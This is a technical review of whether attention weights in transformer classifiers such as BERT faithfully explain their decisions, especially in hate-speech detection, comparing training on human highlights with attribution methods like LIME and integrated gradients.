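Much of a transformer's attention falls on tokens that aren't words. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token. They suspected that a head puts weight there when its usual function doesn't apply. Gradients supported this by showing that changing the weight on the separator hardly affected BERT's output.

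Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a large weight can have so little effect. A head's output is Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the hidden state at position j after the value and output steps. A token's contribution therefore depends on the length of f(x_j) as well as on its weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. They proposed using the length of the weighted vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight.

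For the separator, attention weight and vector length tend to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. In BERT, frequent words also had shorter vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank) but not lower weights (0.06). A heat map of weights will therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words such as "the".

The length of a position's vector after it is multiplied by the attention weight is a better guide than the weight alone to how much that position adds to a head's output. But this length still describes a hidden state rather than a word, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the label.

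Heat maps usually leave out the markers, which can make a word's share of the attention look larger than it is. Suppose the markers and punctuation take 95 per cent of the weight and "idiots" takes 2 per cent. If the heat map rescales the remaining 5 per cent to fill the colour range, "idiots" appears to have 40 per cent of the classifier's attention.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe large language models doing something similar with the first token of a text. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that token sometimes receives 20 to 50 per cent of the attention, regardless of which token it is, because softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant.

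### Following the weights back to the input

Attention rollout uses the weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the opening marker. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W of weights. A transformer also adds each position's old hidden state to the new one, so they replace W with

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,

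where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to the marker and adding up the paths.

For example, in the first layer of a two-layer transformer reading the comment "are vermin", the position of "are" might give all its weight to "vermin", while every other position gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, the marker might give "are" a weight of 0.8 and "vermin" 0.2. Rollout halves the weights in each layer and assigns the other half to the position itself. Half of the content at "are" therefore comes from "vermin" after the first layer. The marker's halved second-layer weights are 0.4 for "are" and 0.1 for "vermin", so the rollout is 0.4 × 0.5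 + 0.1 = 0.3 for "vermin" and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "are". Rollout would highlight "vermin", although a heat map of the last layer would highlight "are".

Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each input token. They tested rollout and flow on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word. For the last layer, that effect had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the weights themselves, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow.

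The gain nearly vanished on a pretrained text classifier. For DistilBERT on film review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients may be a poor standard for that model, because Neely and colleagues found that attribution methods mostly disagree with each other on DistilBERT. Still, the result gives little reason to trust rollout on a similar abuse classifier. Rollout also ignores the length of the vectors, so it counts a large weight on the separator in full.

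### A weight has no sign

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of "abusive". In "I love watching these idiots lose", "love" could have a large weight even if it counted against flagging the comment. A moderator who sees it highlighted would naturally take it as a reason for the flag. Rollout and combined length have the same limitation.

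Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the token x* with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the predicted label ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ.

If the score is positive but ΔC is negative, the highlighted token lowered the probability of the predicted class, and the text counts as a violation. For example, if deleting "love" raises the probability of "abusive" from 0.80 to 0.90, ΔC is −0.10. The table shows the share of violations for attention weights and for three ways of combining them with gradients. In the last dataset, which consists of questions about images, the tokens are image regions.

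| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In nearly a third of the Yelp reviews, removing the most heavily weighted word made the classifier more confident. If the weights were unrelated to whether a word raises or lowers confidence, this would presumably happen in about half the reviews. The weights therefore carry some information about the direction of a word's effect, but far too little to rely on.

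Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to the missing sign. But in the third row of the table, multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient, which keeps every score positive, cut violations by about as much as adding the sign did on Yelp, and by more on AG News. So part of the problem is that the weights identify the wrong token.

The test covers only the top token and counts a tiny negative ΔC the same as a large one. Its result also depends on how the token is removed, so Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods. Violations became more common as they added layers. None of their nine datasets consists of abusive text, but comments that mix friendly and hostile wording resemble their example Yelp review, which contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage".

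### Moving attention in language models

Since 2025, several studies have changed attention inside language models and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this work as a response to the 2019 findings, because visualising attention cannot distinguish patterns that cause a model's behaviour from patterns that only accompany it.

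Changing a model's attention weights can have the opposite effect from what the weights suggest. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small transformers that could follow either a rule based on hierarchical structure or a simpler linear one. Some had heads whose attention seemed to track the hierarchy. When the study made all attention weights equal, one group of these models followed the hierarchical rule more closely.

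High attention doesn't guarantee influence either. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different kinds of text into a model's context and measured how much attention each received from later tokens. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. This comparison used 36 runs and did not manipulate attention itself.

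*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced the output of attention in one layer with the output from a different prompt, then checked whether the model's answer switched to fit that prompt. The answer switched in 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 when the whole hidden state at the same layer was replaced. Replacing the attention output still moved the model's preferences about a seventh as far as replacing the hidden state did, but that was rarely enough to change the answer. Counting only changed answers would have missed this effect, much as counting only changed labels can miss a shift in a classifier's score.

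The study closest to the original dispute is *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, from July 2026. It tested whether models predict text better when they give more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Before the softmax, it added a constant to the score of every such token, in every head and layer:

α'_qj = softmax_j(q_qᵀ k_j / √d + B_j), where B_j = δ for these tokens and 0 for all others.

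With δ = 2, the intervention raised the attention they received by 16 to 24 per cent, but predictions mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant change. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

The null results are not conclusive. The mean weight on the favoured tokens rose only from about 1.1 per cent to 1.3 or 1.4, which may be too small a change to have an effect. The study confirmed this shift only for tokens five positions away, but many of its prediction tests concern distances of 40 or more. It also changed all heads at once, so it could have disrupted useful heads along with idle ones.

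*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses a more selective design for multiple-choice questions. It redirects attention in a few chosen heads without changing their values, then tests whether the model picks the option that the redirected attention favours. A control changes the values but not the weights, which separates the effect of where a head attends from the effect of the information it takes from there. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) introduces a new form of attention and, as a similar safeguard, pairs every measurement of its weights with a comparison of the model's output.

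In another experiment in the July study, the same kind of token did help. GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B lost less accuracy in predicting later words when commas were inserted at clause boundaries than when random words were inserted. The study's explanation is that a new comma gives the model an additional hidden state for gathering context, while extra attention to an existing comma only increases the weight on a hidden state whose content is already fixed.

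## Whether training attention on human highlights makes it faithful

If ordinary training lets attention weights fall almost anywhere, one remedy is to have people mark the words that justify a label and then penalise attention to other words during training. This should make the weights more plausible, because it pushes them towards words that people chose, but it makes them more faithful only if those words also determine the classifier's decisions.

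### The HateXplain highlights

Mathew and colleagues built HateXplain partly for this kind of training. They used lists of hateful terms to find posts, and three crowd workers labelled each post and named the groups it attacked. If most of the workers judged a post hateful or offensive, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label. By majority label, the dataset has 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. Mathew and colleagues left out another 919 posts that got three different labels. The average post has 23 tokens, and people marked an average of about 5.5 in each abusive post.

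To turn the marks into target weights, Mathew and colleagues take the share m_i of annotators who marked token i and apply a softmax with a temperature τ:

t_i = exp(m_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j/τ).

If all three annotators mark "vermin" in "they are all vermin" and one of them also marks "all", then with a temperature of τ = 1, "vermin" gets a target weight of 0.44 and the unmarked "they" gets 0.16. With τ = 0.2, these targets are 0.95 and 0.006, so a low temperature concentrates the target weight on the marked words. In normal posts, every token gets the same target. Training penalizes mismatches between attention and these targets as well as wrong labels. The mismatch penalty applies to the attention layer in the recurrent network and to the opening marker's attention weights in the last layer of BERT.

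### Four scores for a highlight

Two of HateXplain's scores measure plausibility. Token F1 is an ordinary F1 score for how well the model's highlighted tokens match the ones people marked. The stricter IoU F1 divides the number of tokens in both highlights by the number in either (intersection over union) and counts a match only if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose people marked four tokens and the network highlights three. If two of the three are among the four, the overlap is 2/5, which does not count as a match, and token F1 is 0.57. If all three are among the four, the overlap is 3/4, which counts as a match, and token F1 is 0.86. A moderate improvement in the highlights can therefore produce a very large rise in IoU F1.

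The other two scores measure faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the highlighted tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means the prediction weakens when the highlighted words are removed. Low sufficiency means those words alone are enough for the prediction, so a lower score is better.

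In the earlier example, the comment "@mod_team only idiots would defend this ruling" scored 0.94. The score fell to 0.92 without "idiots" and to 0.15 without "@mod_team". Suppose also that "idiots" alone scores 0.30 and "@mod_team" alone scores 0.90. A highlight on "idiots" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.64, which are both poor. A highlight on "@mod_team" has a comprehensiveness of 0.79 and a sufficiency of 0.04, which are both good.

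Mathew and colleagues used the five highest-scoring tokens as the highlight for these tests. Five tokens are more than a fifth of an average post, and removing any five might weaken a prediction. They give no figure for five random tokens, so the test scores are useful mainly for comparing networks.

### The first results

The table shows how training on highlights changed the attention weights. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the weights rank highlighted tokens above the others, without requiring a cutoff.

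| Network | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, trained on highlights | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

In the recurrent network, the weights became much more plausible, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got slightly worse. BERT got worse on all four measures. When Mathew and colleagues increased the penalty on attention, plausibility and sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness fell. The trained BERT also relied on words that its attention weights did not pick out. Removing the five words chosen by LIME, a method that alters the input and measures how the output changes, lowered BERT's confidence by 0.500, compared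 with 0.424 for the five words with the most attention.

### Training a single attention head

Eilertsen and colleagues got far better agreement with people by training one of BERT's 144 attention heads. In their method, Supervised Rational Attention, r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators who marked anything marked token i, and 0 otherwise. If a_i is the opening marker's weight on token i, rescaled to sum to 1 over the n tokens, training minimises

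L = L_C + α · (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − r_i)²,

where L_C is the penalty for wrong labels. The second term applies only to abusive posts with highlights, and α is 10 in the main experiments.

This penalty cannot reach zero when people marked several words, because the weights sum to 1 and the targets sum to more than 1. It is still lowest when the marked tokens share all the weight equally. In a post of 23 tokens with five marked, the sum of squares is 3.2 in that case, compared with 4.0 if one marked token has all the weight and 4.6 if all 23 tokens have equal weight.

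The next table compares the result with the BERT scores from HateXplain, which Eilertsen and colleagues use as their baseline, and with their network trained without the attention penalty (α = 0).

| Measure | BERT, from HateXplain | Own network, α = 0 | Own network, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.122 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | – | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | – | 0.417 |
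| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | – | −0.013 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

IoU F1 rose fourfold over the published BERT, but token F1 rose by less than a third and AUPRC fell slightly. The lower AUPRC means the trained head ranks the marked words no better than ordinary BERT's last layer did, so much of the gain in IoU F1 must come from where the cutoff falls between highlighted and other words. Training did change the head itself, raising the correlation between its weights and the human marks from −0.08 to 0.62.

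Subgroup AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates abusive from normal posts that mention the same group, appears to drop from 0.762 to 0.714. The highlights did not cause this drop, since the network scored 0.717 without them (middle column). Something else about the new implementation must have lowered the score.

Comprehensiveness has no such control. It fell by 0.030, about one and a half times the standard deviation between the five runs (0.019), so the fall may be due to chance. The trained head also tends to mark fewer words than people do, with a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579. If the test removed only those words, it would weaken the prediction less than removing five words would. The figures therefore don't show that training made attention less faithful, but they also don't show the improvement one would expect if the classifier had come to depend on the highlighted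 words.

Sufficiency did improve, to −0.013, which means the network was on average slightly more confident when it received only the highlighted words than when it received the whole post. Both results would make sense if the highlighted words were enough to produce the label but the rest of the post often was too, as in a comment with two insults. A moderator could then accept the highlight as a good reason for the flag, but couldn't conclude that the post would have passed without those words.

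### How agreement can rise without reliance

The choice of head made almost no difference. Eilertsen and colleagues chose layer 8 and head 7, counting from zero, but all twelve heads in that layer reached an IoU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. Averaging the heads of any layer from 6 to 11 worked about as well. Macro F1 stayed between 0.665 and 0.687 throughout.

If almost any head can be trained to match human highlights while the classifier performs as before, the classifier probably doesn't depend much on what that head does. Training one head constrains only one route by which information from a word can reach the opening marker. The information can also pass through the other eleven heads in the layer or through the three layers that follow.

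One of their examples also supports this. In a friendly post that contains a reclaimed racial slur, the trained head gave 99 per cent of its weight to the two pieces of the slur, and the classifier correctly labelled the post harmless. The slur can hardly be the reason for that label. The head seems to have learned to mark offensive words, whichever label the classifier assigns.

In another example, a post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. After training on human highlights, the classifier's attention moved to the comparison, which people had also highlighted, and the probability it gave to "hate speech" rose from 7 to 39 per cent. It still labelled the post "offensive", although its attention matched people's reasons for labelling it "hate speech".

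Mihaila (2026) would give less weight to the comprehensiveness result. *Learning to Explain* notes that removing words produces text unlike the model's training data, and that a model able to reach an answer in several ways can compensate for a missing word. Mihaila therefore considers agreement with people a more principled test for high-stakes uses. These are good reasons to doubt small differences in comprehensiveness, but agreement with people still measures only plausibility.

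Mihaila's own system, for example, leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict human marks from the attention weights of BERT's last layer. Trained only on film reviews and a grammar task, it reached a token F1 of 0.473 on HateXplain, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. BERT's reasoning stayed the same, so the better agreement with human marks gives no new information about that reasoning. Mihaila also trained and tested the system only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly, but a moderator may most need an explanation for a wrong decision.

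### Learning the highlights first

In *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) object to using highlights as attention targets. When people mark nearly every word of a hateful post, the target weights are almost equal, just as they are for a normal post. This could partly explain BERT's poor result in the original study, but the recurrent network learned well from the same targets.

An alternative, masked rationale prediction, trains BERT in two stages. First, BERT receives each token's vector together with a second vector that shows whether people marked the token. Half of these second vectors are blanked out, and the network learns to predict the missing marks from the rest. It then learns to classify posts from the text alone, with no supervision of its attention.

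The resulting attention agreed with people only barely more than ordinary BERT's did (token F1 of 0.504 against 0.497), but comprehensiveness rose from 0.447 to 0.479. Sufficiency got slightly worse, from 0.057 to 0.067. As a control, Kim and colleagues had another BERT predict masked words instead of masked marks in the first stage, and its comprehensiveness was only 0.401. They don't report how much results varied between runs, so the gain could be partly chance. This method did better on comprehensiveness than training attention directly, but it did far less for IoU F1.

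### Majority, graded and random highlights

HateXplain's annotators often highlighted different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 on their highlights. The average overlap between annotators was 0.35, below the 0.5 needed for a match in IoU F1, so one annotator's highlight would often fail to match another's. Agreement was higher, at 0.62, in HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians highlighted by two experts.

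Muscato and colleagues retrained both methods on other versions of the highlights. Some networks learned from every word that any annotator had marked. Others learned from graded targets that preserve the annotators' disagreement, and their labels preserve it too. The table shows results for Supervised Rational Attention. Its majority row repeats the scores of Eilertsen and colleagues.

| Training highlights | English: IoU F1 | English: token F1 | English: comprehensiveness | Portuguese: IoU F1 | Portuguese: token F1 | Portuguese: comprehensiveness |
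|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| Marked by anyone | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.428 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.259 |
| "Random" | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.268 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.388 |
| Graded, cross-entropy | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.332 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.142 |

The two graded rows differ in how training measures the mismatch with the targets. In English, no new version of either method reached the comprehensiveness of 0.447 that ordinary BERT had in the original study.

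The Portuguese results give more support to the idea that plausibility brings faithfulness, since the versions with higher token F1 mostly had higher comprehensiveness too. But in an earlier study, LIME and a similar method, SHAP, scored 0.91 and 0.85 on the same kind of Portuguese network, about twice the best score here. So attention trained on highlights seems to miss many of the words such a network depends on.

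The "random" row has the best IoU F1 in English, probably because Muscato and colleagues sampled its tokens from the words that annotators had marked. They say only that they sampled randomly, but they present the method as a way to capture variation between annotators. Such a sample would still consist mostly of relevant words. If the network had learned from words drawn at random from the whole post, it would have had nothing consistent to learn, and its highlights should have been poor. Even a program that marked every word would get a token F1 of only about 0.38 on a typical post.

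The lead over majority highlights is also only 0.018, and it disappears in Portuguese. The English scores aren't strictly comparable either, because the new versions average the weights from all positions, while the original used only those from the opening marker.

The definition of IoU F1 is also unclear. Muscato and colleagues mention the usual cutoff in the text, but their appendix gives the formula 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which equals token F1 for a single post. Since the IoU F1 and token F1 columns differ, that formula cannot be the whole calculation. They also used one fixed random seed, so it is unknown how much the new scores would vary between runs.

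They conclude that softer highlights generally work better, and one of their measures, soft comprehensiveness, supports this. It shrinks each token's vector in proportion to its weight instead of deleting the token. By this measure, majority highlights scored 0.442 in English, while "random" highlights and those marked by anyone both scored about 0.51. But the soft and ordinary measures are supposed to test the same quality, and across all the versions their correlation was only 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. A claim that training made attention faithful therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

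Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to judge from the highlights what had probably influenced the model, but such judgements cannot establish faithfulness.

### Short and long highlights

The clearest case of attention becoming faithful comes from outside abuse detection. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a recurrent network to tell how one party in a sentence regards or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the effect is negative and the key word is "hurt". As in targeted abuse detection, the network has to connect an expression with its target, so the scoring network receives each word's distance from both parties.

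To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the prediction. They then ranked the words by attention weight and counted how many came before that one. They also added up the attention on those words, which would average about half of the total if the order were random.

One of the two datasets, GFBF, contains sentences that describe one thing as good or bad for another. People had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average. With ordinary attention, the most influential word ranked about eighth by attention weight, and words ranked above it received 78 per cent of the attention. After training on the highlights, it ranked about second, and words ranked above it received 10 per cent. These figures are for correct predictions, but the results for wrong ones were similar. Training on as few as 100 highlights produced almost the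 same improvement.

In MPQA, a collection of opinions in news text, people had marked more than four words on average. Readers who compared the two kinds of attention preferred the trained version in 35 per cent of cases and the ordinary version in 18 per cent, with the rest tied. But the trained version was a poor guide to the network's decisions. The most influential word came about seventeenth, behind words that held 69 per cent of the attention, which is worse than random order.

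Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long highlights contained words the network didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". HateXplain's highlights have about 5.5 words per abusive post, closer to MPQA's length than to GFBF's, so they may be too long to produce faithful attention. Shorter highlights might work better for explicit insults, but they could hardly work for implicit abuse, where people tend to mark words throughout the post because no single word makes it abusive.

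### Whether highlights steer the classifier

Supporters can reply that even if the weights remain imperfect explanations, highlights are useful because they steer the network towards the right words. *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* makes this argument for YouTube comments, because abusive comments often contain harmless sentences too. Its annotators labelled every sentence in 11,540 comments, and the words of the abusive sentences became the attention targets. After training, the weight in the earlier example moved from "fret" to the insult.

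If highlights steer a classifier well, its accuracy should improve. The next table compares networks trained with and without them.

| Study | Network | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | Recurrent | Macro F1 | 0.614 | 0.629 |
| Mathew and colleagues | BERT | Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, English | BERT | Macro F1 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, Portuguese | BERT | Macro F1 | 0.903 | 0.910 |
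| Kim and colleagues | BERT | Macro F1 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| YouTube comments | Recurrent | AUC | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| Zhong and colleagues, MPQA | Recurrent | Accuracy | 0.624 | 0.687 |
| Zhong and colleagues, GFBF | Recurrent | Accuracy | 0.804 | 0.887 |

Using highlights gave better results in every comparison, but the large gains all came from the sentiment study by Zhong and colleagues, which trained recurrent networks on small datasets. That study also provides the best evidence that steering attention matters. The network was more accurate when the highlights were used to train its attention than when it learned to predict them as a side task, which gave an accuracy of only 0.630 on MPQA and 0.851 on GFBF.

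The YouTube comparison is also fairly good evidence, because the network without attention training was given the same sentence labels, in the form of extra training examples. The gain was statistically significant over five splits of the data. It was larger for some kinds of target, such as abuse based on ideology, religion or politics, where the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.508 to 0.610.

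However, the successful version passed both attention and the highlights through small trainable layers and rewarded similarity between the outputs, rather than comparing the two directly. In principle, those layers could learn to produce the same output whatever the attention weights were. They evidently didn't do so completely, since the trained network put its highest average weight on an abusive sentence more often than the other networks did. Direct comparison raised AUC by only about one point. The study did not test whether attention was faithful.

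The evidence for steering BERT's attention is weak. The gain Eilertsen and colleagues report in English could be due to chance. As they raised α from 0.05 to 100, IoU F1 climbed from 0.397 to 0.572, but macro F1 varied between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. If attention to the marked words were improving the decisions, increasing it should have raised macro F1. They also report a macro F1 of 0.796 after leaving out 335 test posts with doubtful labels, but they found those posts by reviewing the classifier's apparent errors, so removing them was bound to raise the score.

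Kim and colleagues' gain of 2.4 points is larger, and their control had the same two-stage training without highlights. But their method does not steer attention directly, so the gain is better evidence for using highlights than for training attention.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven effects on news sentences, using newer tests. The study trained the last-layer attention of BERT and RoBERTa, a related transformer, on words that experts had marked as biased. The larger RoBERTa improved to a macro F1 of 0.863, while the other networks gained less or got slightly worse.

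Chen and colleagues masked the marked words, then restored the outputs that a few attention heads had produced for the original sentence. They measured how much this recovered the classifier's ability to separate biased from neutral sentences. The recovery varied substantially between networks and was not consistently greater in larger ones. This test identifies heads that carry information about the marked words, but it doesn't show that a heat map of any head's weights would explain a decision.

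## Which method should supply the highlights, and whether they help moderators

Researchers who want to know which words a classifier relied on can measure each word's effect on the output directly instead of using attention weights. Bastings and Filippova argue for this approach in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They find that in many papers on both sides of the debate, the aim is to identify the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who wants to understand and improve the model. Input attribution methods are designed for that purpose, so they see no argument for using attention once a paper has stated this aim and reader.

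An attribution method typically follows the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed the words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that far could show the gradients instead. Using attention weights avoids extra computation, but the saving is small because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network.

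The argument is weaker for moderators than for developers. A developer who learns that a classifier relies on "@mod_team" can fix the training data. A moderator is judging a single comment and may find it useful to have the insult highlighted, even if the classifier relied on something else. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention could be useful for other readers and other aims.

### Four ways to measure a word's effect

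Leave-one-out is the simplest method. Suppose a classifier gives the comment "you are no idiot" a 0.30 probability of being abusive. Deleting each word in turn might give these results:

| Deleted word | Probability without it | Score (0.30 minus that probability) |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| are | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| no | 0.93 | −0.63 |
| idiot | 0.03 | 0.27 |

"Idiot" raises the probability and "no" lowers it. Attention weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative. The scores add up to −0.31, so they do not account for the 0.30. This is because the words do not act independently, and "no" matters so much only because "idiot" follows it. The method needs one run for the full text and one for each word, so a 40-word comment takes 41 runs.

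Gradient times input needs only one run forwards and one backwards. Write x_i for the vector of word i and f for the classifier's output. The gradient ∇f with respect to x_i has one number per coordinate, which shows how fast f would change if that coordinate changed. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the word. Gradient times input instead multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector:

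score_i = ∇_{x_i} f · x_i.

If the word's vector is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The score estimates how much f would fall if the word's vector were set to zero, assuming f changes at a constant rate as the vector shrinks to zero.

Integrated gradients drops that assumption. Suppose a word's vector is a single number, and f rises evenly from 0 to 1 as that number goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For a word with the value 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although the word is responsible for the whole output. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as zeros or a mask token, and averages the gradient at m points between the baseline and the actual text:

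score_i = (1/m) Σ_k ∇_{x_i} f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (x_i − b_i).

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

LIME makes many copies of the comment with random words masked, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME needs no access to the network's internals, so it would also work on a commercial service that returns only a score for the comment, but it may take a thousand runs or more to explain one comment.

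### Tests with a known answer

Nobody normally knows which words a classifier relied on, so there is nothing to check these scores against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by adding words that they knew determined the label. They enlarged a dataset by 20 per cent with copies of its texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled each copy according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token means "toxic" and another means "not toxic". In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only when a third token is also present. In the last version, two tokens occur together and their order determines the label.

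The classifiers learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, they were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the labels, so a faithful method should rank them first. The table shows each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted, on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The results for integrated gradients use the baseline that worked best for each network, and those for LIME use 3,000 masked copies.

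| Network | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Length of gradient | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BERT | Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
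| BERT | LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The length of the gradient was the worst method for the LSTM and almost perfect for BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the coordinates of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length, precision fell from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.46. A method with a precision near 0.5 on the two-token rules can still fail badly. When gradient length was used to rank tokens for the LSTM, a developer would have had to read 26 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the "token in context" rule.

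The advice to measure importance directly is sound only if the method has been tested on the same kind of network. If a BERT classifier reacts to "@mod_team" regardless of what else a comment contains, the length of the gradient would probably reveal the problem. But a length is never negative, so, like an attention weight, it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the abuse score.

The test is also fairly easy, since a real insult rarely decides a label with such certainty. A method that fails it is unlikely to do well on ordinary comments, but one that passes may still do badly on them. All the results come from a single training run. Bastings and colleagues did not score attention, so their results show that some attribution methods can find a known reason for a label, but not that attention would miss it.

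### Attention and LIME on the same classifiers

Mathew and colleagues compared attention with LIME, an attribution method, on abusive text. They took the five tokens with the most attention and the five with the highest LIME scores from the same trained classifiers. They then measured comprehensiveness, which is how much confidence falls when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept. A lower sufficiency score is better.

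| Network | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 0.278 | 0.308 | 0.001 | −0.075 |
| BERT | 0.447 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent, trained on highlights | 0.281 | 0.343 | 0.039 | −0.075 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.424 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME seems more faithful than attention. LIME has better sufficiency in every comparison, but comprehensiveness is similar on the two ordinary networks, where LIME is better by 0.030 on one and worse by 0.011 on the other. They do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

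LIME should also have an advantage in this comparison, because it chooses words by masking them and observing the output, and the test similarly removes words and observes the output. On ordinary BERT, LIME barely differs from attention, which counts in attention's favour or at least suggests that five tokens out of 23 are too many to separate two reasonable rankings. The gaps in comprehensiveness are widest for the networks whose attention Mathew and colleagues trained to match human highlights. LIME had no such constraint and could still follow what the classifier used.

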